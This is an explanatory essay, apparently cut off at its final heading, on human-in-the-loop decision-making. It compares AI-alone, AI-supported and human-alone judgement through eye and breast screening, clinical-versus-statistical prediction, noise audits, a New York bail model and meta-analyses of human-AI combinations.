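# Human-in-the-loop decisions: AI-supported versus purely human judgement, and the comparison with pilots and autopilots

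## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who must make or approve a decision before it takes effect, in a process where software does part of the assessment. The phrase has spread along with software that can assess a case about as well as a trained person, in medicine, finance, law and elsewhere. An institution with such software can leave the decision to the person, hand it to the software, or let the person decide with the software's advice. All three arrangements exist in eye screening for people with diabetes, so they can be compared there.

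### One photograph, three arrangements

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, may cause no symptoms until it is well advanced, and it is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Screening programmes therefore photograph diabetic patients' retinas regularly and use the pictures to decide who needs to see a specialist.

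One way to screen for diabetic retinopathy is to send photographs of the patient's eyes to an expert elsewhere. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* that the reading may come days or weeks after the visit. This is a human-alone decision, meaning that a person decides without any output from an AI system.

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved IDx-DR, a program that interprets photographs of the retina. It was the first device the FDA had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, CLP Magazine reported. The clinic photographs the retina and uploads the images to a server, and the software returns one of two results, the positive one with an instruction to refer the patient (Lee, 2018, for the American Academy of Ophthalmology). This is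 an AI-alone decision, meaning that the system's output is the decision and no person reviews the case first.

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the maker, tested a newer system of the same kind, AEYE-DS. An operator with no experience of retinal imaging takes one photograph of each eye. If the software rejects an image as too poor, the operator tries again, up to three times, and then up to three more times after giving drops that widen the pupil. Once the images pass, the software reports either "detected" or "not detected". In the first trial, which enrolled patients in 2020 and 2021, the system flagged 93% of the people who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 91% of those who did not. Because only about 12% of the patients had the condition, roughly four in ten of the people it flagged did not have it.

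That record would be poor for a diagnosis but may be quite acceptable for a referral, which is all the system decides. In eye screening, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, "autonomous" means that no physician reviews the images at the point of care; the output selects patients to see a specialist and is not a final diagnosis. If the software wrongly flags a patient, a doctor can soon correct the mistake, but a patient it wrongly clears goes home without that check.

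An AI-supported decision lies between these two. A person makes the final decision after seeing the system's advice. For example, a grader looks at a photograph with the software's reading beside it, then decides the grade.

Real programmes mix the arrangements, so the labels can mislead. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes a model that European programmes increasingly favour, in which software analyses every image first and human graders review those it marks as likely positives. Images that look clearly negative may skip the graders altogether. The roadmap counts this as keeping a human in the loop, which is accurate for the flagged patients, but software alone decides for any patient whose images skip the graders.

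In the British breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram, and arbitration settles disagreements (at some centres it covers every proposed recall). In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when software replaces the second reader. In another design, which *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* calls a concurrent overlay, both radiologists see the software's marks on the image during their ordinary reading. A hospital could describe either design as "radiologists working with AI", but the first reader forms an opinion independently of the software only in the second-reader design.

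### In the loop, on the loop, and full automation

With a human in the loop, a person has to approve or make the decision before the machine's output can take effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, nobody watches the individual cases, although somebody may look over the totals from time to time.

If a human in the loop steps away, the cases wait, whereas if a human on the loop steps away, the machine carries on with nobody to stop it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Humanwashing* by asking designers whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction. A human on the loop and full automation therefore both produce AI-alone decisions, because nobody reviews the case before the output takes effect.

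Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give examples from clinical trials. A human is in the loop when software selects candidates for a trial and a researcher reviews each selection. If software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes on only those it cannot interpret, the human is on the loop. They add a third term from the European Union's 2019 guidelines, "human in command", for people who keep ultimate authority over the system and its objectives. Their example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects the software's safety predictions, but this is hard to distinguish from their example of a human in the loop. The term is more useful for describing a hospital board's power to decide whether to use the software at all.

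Wilson and colleagues object to this sort of blurring. They point out that the loop comes from the engineering of remotely controlled machines, where sensors feed a controller, the controller drives the moving parts, and a distant operator can be part of the circuit. Reading a scan involves no such feedback. The phrase also has other meanings. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. In machine learning, it can refer to people who correct a system while it is still learning, which is a real loop but provides no oversight of the decisions the finished system makes later. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", after greenwashing, for using the phrase to make a system look safe without saying what the person in it does. They also see a legal temptation to include a nominal human, because certain protections in European data law cover only decisions "based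 solely on automated processing", and that person's presence may be enough to escape them.

They are right that the term is vague. Their objection to the image of a loop matters less, because the lunch test works even if nothing travels in a circle. But the test shows only who has the power to stop a decision, so a grader who approves two hundred readings an hour without opening a photograph also counts as being in the loop.

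### Four functions inside one decision

"The machine decides" is a coarse description even when it is true. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that automation can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each of the four to a different degree, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Applied to the retinal photograph, the scheme looks like this:

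| Function | Expert reads alone | Grader sees the software's reading | Software reads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff take the photograph | Staff take the photograph | Staff take the photograph; software rejects poor images |
| Analysing it | Expert looks for damage | Software looks, then the grader looks | Software looks for damage |
| Choosing | Expert decides on referral | Grader decides on referral | Software applies a cut-off that its maker chose |
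| Acting | Staff arrange the referral | Staff arrange the referral | Staff arrange the referral |

Even the "autonomous" product automates only the middle of the process. A person still operates the camera before it and books the appointment after it. An autopilot goes further, because it also moves the aircraft's controls.

The scheme also shows that keeping a person "in the loop" guarantees only that they perform the third function, choosing. Either a person or software may perform the first two. A grader who has the photograph and the software's reading can disagree based on the evidence, but one who receives only the word "detected" can only accept it or guess.

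Software that takes over an analysis may not answer the same question a person would. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, its record of the IDx-DR decision, warns that the software detects diabetic retinopathy and no other disease. An expert looking at the same image may also notice possible glaucoma, but a comparison of accuracy on retinopathy alone would miss that difference. Parasuraman and colleagues made the point more generally, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They wanted designers to judge a proposed level of automation first by how it affects people's performance, and only then by the machine's reliability and how harmful bad outcomes would be.

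### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a clinic reports that its graders do better with the software than without it, but doesn't report how well the software does by itself. Readers would need that result too to judge whether the improvement is good news.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use two terms that keep the comparisons apart. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means that people with AI do better than both people alone and AI alone. The accuracies below are invented:

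| Clinic | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Augmentation? | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 86% | Yes | No |
| B | 80% | 90% | 93% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 85% | 75% | 82% | No | No |

In clinic A, the software's advice improves the graders' accuracy from 80% to 86%, but the software would make fewer mistakes on its own. In clinic C, the advice makes the reader less accurate.

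Out of 1,000 photographs, the software alone gets 100 wrong. Suppose the grader in clinic A overrides it 100 times, correcting 30 errors but making 70 correct readings wrong. That leaves 100 − 30 + 70 = 140 errors, or 86% accuracy. In clinic B, the grader corrects 50 errors and makes 20 correct readings wrong, which leaves 70 errors, or 93% accuracy.

The same bookkeeping works for any yes-or-no decision. Let *a* be the software's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. Then

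accuracy of the person with AI = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

A person reviewing the software's answers raises accuracy above *a*, the software's own accuracy, only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of the software's errors that the person corrects and *s* is the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. For software that is right 90% of the time, *c* must be more than nine times *s*. At 99%, it must be more than 99 times *s*. So as the software improves, a person with the same habits of overriding it finds it harder to add anything. This calculation does not measure how well real people choose when to override.

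Which comparison matters depends on whether the machine could decide by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A clinic that must have a human grader, for example, will want that grader to do as well as possible. Where full automation is an option, beating the unaided person is not enough, because the clinic could use whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation on average, but no synergy, across the experiments they pooled.

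### Two uses of the pilot comparison

Arguments about people and AI often turn to the cockpit, and they do so for opposite purposes.

The hopeful argument from aviation is that doctors and judges should do better with AI than without it, because aircraft have long had autopilots, the pilots stayed, and a pilot with automation is safer than a pilot alone. This is a claim about augmentation. It compares a pilot with automation to a pilot without it, and leaves out the airliner with nobody in the cockpit. Even if the claim is entirely correct, it cannot show that the human adds anything to a machine that could do the job alone.

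The comparison with pilots also serves as a warning that a pilot who only watches may lose track of what the aircraft is doing and be unready to take over when the automation fails. Wilson and colleagues trace this concern through older research on automation. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris wrote about the poor performance of people who are "out of the loop", meaning chiefly that they lack current information. In 1991, Billings had described "management by consent", which requires the pilot's involvement and so preserves some awareness of the situation. This is close to what is now called a human in the loop, while the warning applies most strongly to a human on the loop.

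Automation can make flying safer overall even if pilots are unready to take over from it and do so badly, because it may prevent many more accidents than those pilots cause. People who cite aviation as an argument for or against AI in hospitals may therefore agree about aviation itself.

### The most accurate decision and the right decider

Most discussions of this subject mix the question of which arrangement produces the most accurate decisions with the question of who ought to decide. Experiments and trials can answer the first, at least for the tasks and kinds of error that someone has measured, but error rates can't settle who ought to decide.

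Kandikatla and Radeljić hold that in medicine and criminal justice AI should support professional judgement and never replace it, because such decisions involve ethical complexity, accountability and human dignity. None of these reasons is that the professional makes fewer mistakes. There can also be accountability without a human making the decision. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR assumes contractual liability in place of the clinicians, and calls the arrangement exceptional.

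In the invented figures for Clinic A, the software alone makes 100 errors in 1,000 photographs, and the grader with the software makes 140. The clinic may have good reasons to keep the grader in charge, such as a patient's wish to have a person answer for the result. It would then be accepting 40 extra errors for those reasons, and it should tell its patients so rather than assure them that the grader is there to make the readings more accurate.

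## Why would decisions made or supported by AI be better than purely human ones?

In the invented clinic figures, the software read photographs more accurately than the grader because the example said so. Anyone who argues for AI-supported decisions in a real institution has to defend that claim and two more:

1. A statistical rule or model judges the cases more accurately, on average, than a person does alone.
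2. A person who sees its output will use it well.
3. The outcome it predicts is the one that matters.

The case for AI-supported decisions depends on how people use the software's output, unlike the case for letting the software decide alone. Evidence that a model predicts better than judges or doctors is therefore an argument for letting the model decide, but it doesn't explain why giving the output to a judge would help. Finding that out requires experiments with people, whereas the accuracy of models and the choice of what they predict can be studied without them.

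### Formulas against experts

The research on accuracy is older than AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, about two ways of combining the facts in a file. To predict whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole, a psychologist using the clinical method reads the file, thinks it over and perhaps talks to colleagues. With the statistical method, a clerk enters the facts into an equation or looks them up in a table, so the same facts always give the same prediction. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, only about twenty comparisons of the two methods existed at the time. In nearly all of them, the statistical method was at least as accurate.

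*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the 136 studies available by 2000, on subjects across human health and behaviour. The statistical method was about 10% more accurate than the clinicians on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that, by his own count, no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinicians.

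Many of the comparisons were ties. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) would count these as wins for the formula, because a formula costs less to run than an expert. That is reasonable when deciding what to buy, but a tie is not evidence that the formula is more accurate. The studies support the claim that a formula seldom does worse than the expert and often does better, even where the expert has more information. They also tested simple formulas, which hardly anyone would now call AI.

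### Why a crude rule can win

Good weights contribute to the formula's advantage, but less than one might expect. A statistician can work out from past cases how much each fact should count, whereas a person may give too much weight to a vivid detail, or weigh the same detail differently from one day to the next. But Kahneman and colleagues describe "reasoned rules", which need no data on outcomes. Someone picks six to eight facts that plainly bear on the outcome, such as an applicant's assets and debts for a loan, gives them equal weight, and adds those that make the outcome more likely and subtracts those that make it less likely. In many settings such a rule predicts about as well as a fitted statistical model.

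If equal weights do nearly as well as the best ones, much of the advantage must come from applying any sensible weights consistently, which experts fail to do. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers whose estimates for the same task on two separate days differed by 71% on average. Fatigue doesn't affect a formula either, so the last file of the afternoon is treated the same as the first.

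Inconsistent judgements can be costly. Suppose a claim will eventually cost an insurer $10,000, and four adjusters, working separately, estimate $8,000, $10,000, $14,000 and $16,000. Their errors are −$2,000, $0, +$4,000 and +$6,000.

*Bias* is the average error, here +2. *Noise* is the spread of the errors around that average, measured as a standard deviation. The four errors lie −4, −2, +2 and +4 from their average, so noise squared is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10. The mean squared error, a standard measure of total inaccuracy, is (4 + 0 + 16 + 36)/4 = 14, which is 2² + 10. In general,

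mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Each error is the bias plus a deviation *d*, so its square is bias² + 2 × bias × *d* + *d*². The deviations add up to zero, so the middle term disappears in the average, leaving bias² plus the average of *d*², which measures noise. Kahneman said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that bias and noise are in principle equally important, but that people who discuss judgement talk almost entirely about bias.

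Now replace the four adjusters with a rule that always gives $12,000 for this claim, which is their own average. The rule contains no more information than they had and keeps their whole bias, but its squared error is 4 instead of 14. It could overshoot by $3,700 every time and still beat them. (Squaring counts one error of $6,000 as heavily as nine errors of $2,000, and treats too high and too low alike. A screening programme in which a missed disease does more harm than a false alarm needs a different measure.)

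Real spreads can be larger than the one in this example. In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same case independently and their answers are compared. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) reproduces an interview in which Kahneman described an audit at an insurance company. The company wrote up realistic cases like those its specialists handled daily, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 specialists each put a dollar value on a case. The results later appeared in *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference between two underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%, as when one asks $9,500 and another $16,700. Claims adjusters differed by 43%. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives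 in various industries what difference they would expect, the median answer was 10%.

Experience doesn't seem to reduce this disagreement. In two financial firms that Kahneman and colleagues audited, it averaged 48% and 60%. Among staff with five or more years in the job, it was 46% and 62%.

However, an audit measures how much answers differ from one another, not how accurate they are. If one underwriter charges more because she knows something about shipping that her colleagues don't, the audit counts her insight as noise, and a rule that removed it would make the prices worse. I doubt that much of a 55% spread is insight, but the audit alone can't rule it out.

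A rule can also be consistently wrong. Sibony concedes in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that an algorithm trained on biased human judgements may repeat the bias in every decision. He thinks the algorithm should then be fixed. That is reasonable as long as somebody checks for bias, because people have no reason to suspect it when the answers are perfectly consistent.

### Bail in New York

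After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. As Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, the decision depends on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared the judges' predictions with a model's in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

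The study used several hundred thousand bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Its model combined many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the ones before it (gradient boosting), and used only information that the judges also had at the hearing. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court.

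Next they simulated a policy in which a computer released defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, until it reached a chosen release rate. This policy cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of people in jail as under the judges, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime. ("Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to appear in court.) Every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. The policy could therefore improve on the judges' decisions even if the judges were aiming to prevent violence or treat racial groups fairly.

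The records show outcomes only for the defendants a judge released, not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is the *selective-labels problem*. The judge may have jailed a defendant because of something that isn't in the file, such as how he behaved at the hearing. In that case, assuming he would have behaved like a released defendant with the same file would make the model look better than it is, because the model would get credit for releasing people who were more dangerous than their files suggested.

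Kleinberg and colleagues took advantage of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, and that chance largely decides which judge hears which case. Different judges therefore see similar mixes of defendants. Here is the idea with invented numbers:

| | Defendants | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 1,000 | 800 | 110 |
| Lenient judge | 1,000 | 900 | 140 |
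| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 100 the model rates riskiest | 1,000 | 800 | 90 |

Of the 100 people the model removes from the lenient judge's releases, 50 had failed to appear. That leaves 90 failures among the remaining 800, compared with 110 among the strict judge's 800. These figures all come from defendants who were released, so the comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved.

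The method can show that a model chooses better whom to jail from among the defendants a lenient judge released, but not what would happen if the model freed people whom even lenient judges jail. A large cut in the jail population would require freeing such people. The researchers had to estimate their outcomes from released defendants with similar files, and then check how much the results would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than their files suggested. I would therefore trust the direction of the result more than the 41.9% figure.

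Later work supports the same conclusion for some judges. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* quotes an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The estimate is a minimum because it counts only judges whose mistakes the method could demonstrate. The others may predict well or make mistakes that the data can't reveal.

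Evidence that one model outperforms people also doesn't show that another will, so a court that buys a risk score needs evidence about that particular score. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables, but according to *Psychological AI* it predicts no more accurately than online workers with little or no experience of the task.

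The simulation also leaves out the judge and computes what would happen if the ranking alone determined the decision, so it is evidence for decisions made by AI alone. Courts usually give the score to a judge, who may override it, and a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that judges who received a score were not clearly more accurate.

### The broken leg

Meehl, who favoured statistical prediction over human judgement, also gave the classic objection to it. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he broke his leg this morning. No sensible person would stick with the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

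So people should be free to overrule a formula, and even advocates of formulas such as Kahneman and colleagues want managers to have that authority "in clear-cut cases". But few reasons are as good as a broken leg, which is easy to verify and all but settles the question. An impression such as "he seemed evasive" is neither easy to verify nor close to decisive, yet it may feel just as compelling to the person who had it.

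As with the clinic's graders, bad overrides can outweigh good ones. Suppose a rule makes 100 errors, 20 of them broken legs, and a reviewer catches all 20, which leaves 80. If the reviewer also overrides 50 cases that only look special, and the rule was right about 45 of them, those overrides add 45 errors and correct 5. The total is then 120, which is 20 more than the rule would have made alone.

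A better defence of the expert is that some experts' hunches are very good. Gary Klein, a psychologist, had studied fire commanders who sensed danger in a burning building before they could say why. Kahneman had spent his career on errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to find out where they disagreed and ended up largely agreeing. Intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not, however confident they feel.

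Bail judges get poor feedback on their decisions. A judge who jails someone never learns whether that person would have come back to court. This gap in the records is a problem for researchers, and it also limits what the judge can learn. Loan officers likewise never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. In these jobs, twenty years of experience may do more to raise confidence than to improve judgement.

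Klein and Kahneman's conditions don't clearly separate the tasks that suit people from those that suit machines, because a model also learns best in a regular environment with good records. When the cues are weak, a formula may still get some predictive value from them by using them consistently. When there is nothing to predict from, both people and formulas will fail.

### Cases unlike the old ones

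The predictions of a model fitted to past cases rely on new cases resembling them. New York changed its bail law in 2020, which altered who could be held at all, but a model fitted to defendants from 2008 to 2013 would have kept producing scores in the same format. A score of 0.3 doesn't show how many similar defendants, if any, were in the data used to fit the model.

People have an advantage over a formula in that they can sometimes tell when a case is strange. But they may still not know what to do about it, since their experience, like the formula, is based on past cases. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, a study of people forecasting with a model's help, found that algorithms do not necessarily beat people in some deeply uncertain settings. It also found that the ability to tell when the model would help was closely related to the ability to forecast well, which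 suggests that a mediocre forecaster may be a poor check on the model.

Part of the answer is for someone to keep comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and to refit or withdraw the model when the predictions become less accurate. But this works only where outcomes are known soon enough, and it doesn't help the first patients or defendants who differ from those in the model's training data.

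### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can be accurate and up to date but still do harm because it predicts the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard example. American health systems used a commercial program to pick patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

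Sicker patients do cost more, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same cost-based score. At the score where patients were automatically put forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

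The program predicted costs well for both groups, so testing its cost predictions would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the program's scores with a separate measure of health. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the bias by 84%. A wrong target in a formula can be fixed, and outsiders can find it because it is written down. A doctor's unconscious preference for patients who already use a lot of care isn't written down, so it can't be corrected in the same way. But the program's target affected patients wherever hospitals used it, while a doctor's habit affects only one practice.

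Some decisions may have no correct answer to aim for. Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, describes the world of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book as one of "bullseyes waiting to be hit". An insurance claim eventually costs a definite amount, but no later event reveals the correct prison sentence for a robbery. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* reports a study of criminal sentences in which the average was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. This is seriously unfair to whoever draws the harsher judge, and a rule could remove that unfairness. But the rule wouldn't make the sentences correct, because judges disagree partly about what punishment is for, and predicting reoffending more accurately won't settle that.

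### What language models change

Somebody had to turn a case into numbers before the older formulas could be used. Kahneman and colleagues note that a rule may be unworkable when its inputs are idiosyncratic or hard to code consistently. Language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, can read the case notes, letters and police report directly. By 2025 and 2026 this had made the broken-leg objection weaker than it was in 1954. If the notes mention the broken leg, the model can take it into account even if nobody planned for it. The model still can't use information that nobody wrote down, such as a remark the patient made on the way out.

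The gain comes with some loss of consistency, which was the old formulas' main strength. A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so the same file can produce two different answers. Its operator can turn off most of that randomness, but the answer may still change if someone rewords the file or reorders the facts. To measure this inconsistency, a hospital or court could submit each case to the model many times in different wordings, which would be cheaper than the noise audit Kahneman ran on underwriters.

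Kleinberg and colleagues fitted their bail model to what defendants did, whereas a general-purpose language model has learned largely from what people wrote. Unless someone tests it against outcomes, its assessment of a defendant may reflect what people tend to say about such defendants. The 136 studies were of formulas, so they are not evidence that a language model will do better than a judge. Asking it only "Is this person high risk?" also leaves the risk unspecified.

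In one sensible design, the language model reads the file and fills in a form with the number of missed court dates, whether the defendant has a fixed address, and anything unusual that a person should look at. A formula fitted to real outcomes then makes the prediction, and always gives the same answer for the same form. A clerk can check the form against the file, which is much easier than checking a prediction.

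## Do people with AI decide better than people alone or AI alone?

On average, people with AI decide better than people alone, but worse than whichever is better alone, the person or the AI. Two large syntheses of experiments found this, one covering mostly older prediction systems and the other generative AI. The invented clinic A fits this average, since its software helps the graders but would make fewer mistakes without them. Individual results vary widely, and in the first randomised trial of a risk score with a real judge, the advice produced no measurable gain.

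### A common scale

One experiment counts correctly classified images, and another measures errors in predicted house prices. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, has to put them on a common scale before it can average them. The scale here is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

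*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two means. The pooled standard deviation *s* is the square root of the average of the two groups' squared standard deviations, with more weight on the larger group. *J* is approximately 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of people in both groups. It shrinks the result slightly, because this measure tends to overestimate differences in small samples.

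Suppose 20 graders working alone average 80% and 20 others working with software average 86%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group. The difference is 6/10 = 0.6 standard deviations. The small-sample correction *J* is 0.98 for *N* = 40, so Hedges' *g* is 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative *g* would mean the graders with software did worse.

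The same 6-point gain would give a *g* of almost 3 if the standard deviation were only 2 points. So a modest improvement can produce a large *g* when everybody does the task about equally well, and nobody can convert a pooled *g* into a number of mistakes avoided.

Researchers test for augmentation by comparing people using AI with people alone, and for synergy by comparing them with whichever scored higher, people alone or AI alone. Because researchers pick the higher scorer from the results, its score may include some luck. This makes synergy slightly harder to show when people alone and AI alone score about the same, but it can't explain large losses to the higher scorer.

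### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 synthesis covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. These yielded 370 effect sizes, since one experiment may test several conditions or measure several outcomes. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

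People working with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference. Both used the same participant pool and interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
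| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On 100 hotel reviews, the AI made 27 mistakes and people using it made 31, so they must have introduced four more errors than they corrected. On 100 bird images, the AI also made 27 mistakes, but people using it made only 10, so they corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors.

In the hotel task, people may have had much to gain from combining their judgement with the AI's. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, both would be wrong on about 12% of the reviews (0.27 × 0.45), so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 88%. The same calculation gives 95% for the birds. Participants came close to that limit with the birds but fell far short of it with the reviews.

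Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Someone who is better than the AI can ignore it and still match the baseline, whereas someone who is worse can match the baseline only by deferring to the AI almost every time. People rarely defer that much, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the synthesis.

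The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, those working with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, people with AI did better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), although there were only 34 effect sizes and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, which gave some reason to hope that generative AI, which produces text and images, would create the synergy that older systems had not.

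### The update on generative AI

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested that hope in *AutoAnalysis* with a new synthesis limited to generative AI. It covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes and has almost no overlap with the earlier set.

| | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
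| People with AI against people alone | *g* = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap, and without eight outlying experiments the estimate shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20. Generative AI hasn't removed the loss, but the figures don't establish that it has made the loss worse.

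The synergy result also comes from only the 54 of 451 experiments that measured what the AI could do by itself, and those 54 may differ from the rest in other ways. The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which appear long after the experiments, so many of the models tested were probably well behind the best available by October 2026.

The gain over people alone may also be overstated, because smaller experiments found larger gains, a pattern that can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard test for missing studies found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the test can't fully rule them out.

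The results also vary between experiments far more than chance would explain. The statistic *I*², which estimates how much of this variation reflects real differences between experiments, exceeds 90% for both comparisons in both syntheses. A hospital or court therefore can't predict its own likely result from the average. The update also pools gains in accuracy with gains in speed and creative quality.

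AI agents did most of the work on the update. They followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 based on titles and abstracts, and included 420 after looking for and reading the full papers. They then extracted the means, standard deviations and sample sizes. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal study of reliability.

A model from a different developer also repeated a random sample of 30 decisions or papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The disagreements on full papers came from papers it couldn't open. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. That is reassuring, but if one paper in ten contained an error, a sample of 30 would still include none of those papers about 4% of the time. The agreement with the 2024 result, which used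 data people had extracted by hand, is better evidence that the automated process hasn't gone badly wrong.

### Explanations and shared work

The two syntheses differ on whether explanations help. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answer made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy, and they advised researchers to spend less effort on the question. In the update, people's gain over working alone was larger when the AI's answer came with an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

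Explanations may have become more useful. A language model can give reasons in sentences that a reader can check, while many older systems could only highlight words or parts of an image. But experiments with explanations may also differ from those without them in the task, the participants or the model, and the analysis doesn't account for these differences because it compares one feature at a time.

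A gain over people alone also doesn't mean that anyone has become better at catching errors. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. An explanation that persuades the person to agree with the AI more often will raise their score towards 90%, even if it is just as persuasive when the AI is wrong. That would improve augmentation without producing synergy, and the update reports a benefit from explanations only for augmentation.

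Dividing the task between the person and the AI looks more promising. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 synthesis, the AI and then the person each made the whole decision. Only three assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The average result of those three was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they established very little. In the update, experiments with some division of labour did better on augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and synergy (*p* = 0.031).

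These *p*-values somewhat overstate the evidence, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features and didn't correct for the number of tests. If someone tests twenty irrelevant features, on average one will pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck, and a value of 0.031 could easily be such a result. Dividing the work between people and AI still makes sense. If a language model extracts the facts from a file and a person judges what they mean, neither has to redo work that the other does better. Institutions can also use a different design, in which they divide the cases instead of the work and let software decide those where its confidence is high.

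### Did people have a chance to learn?

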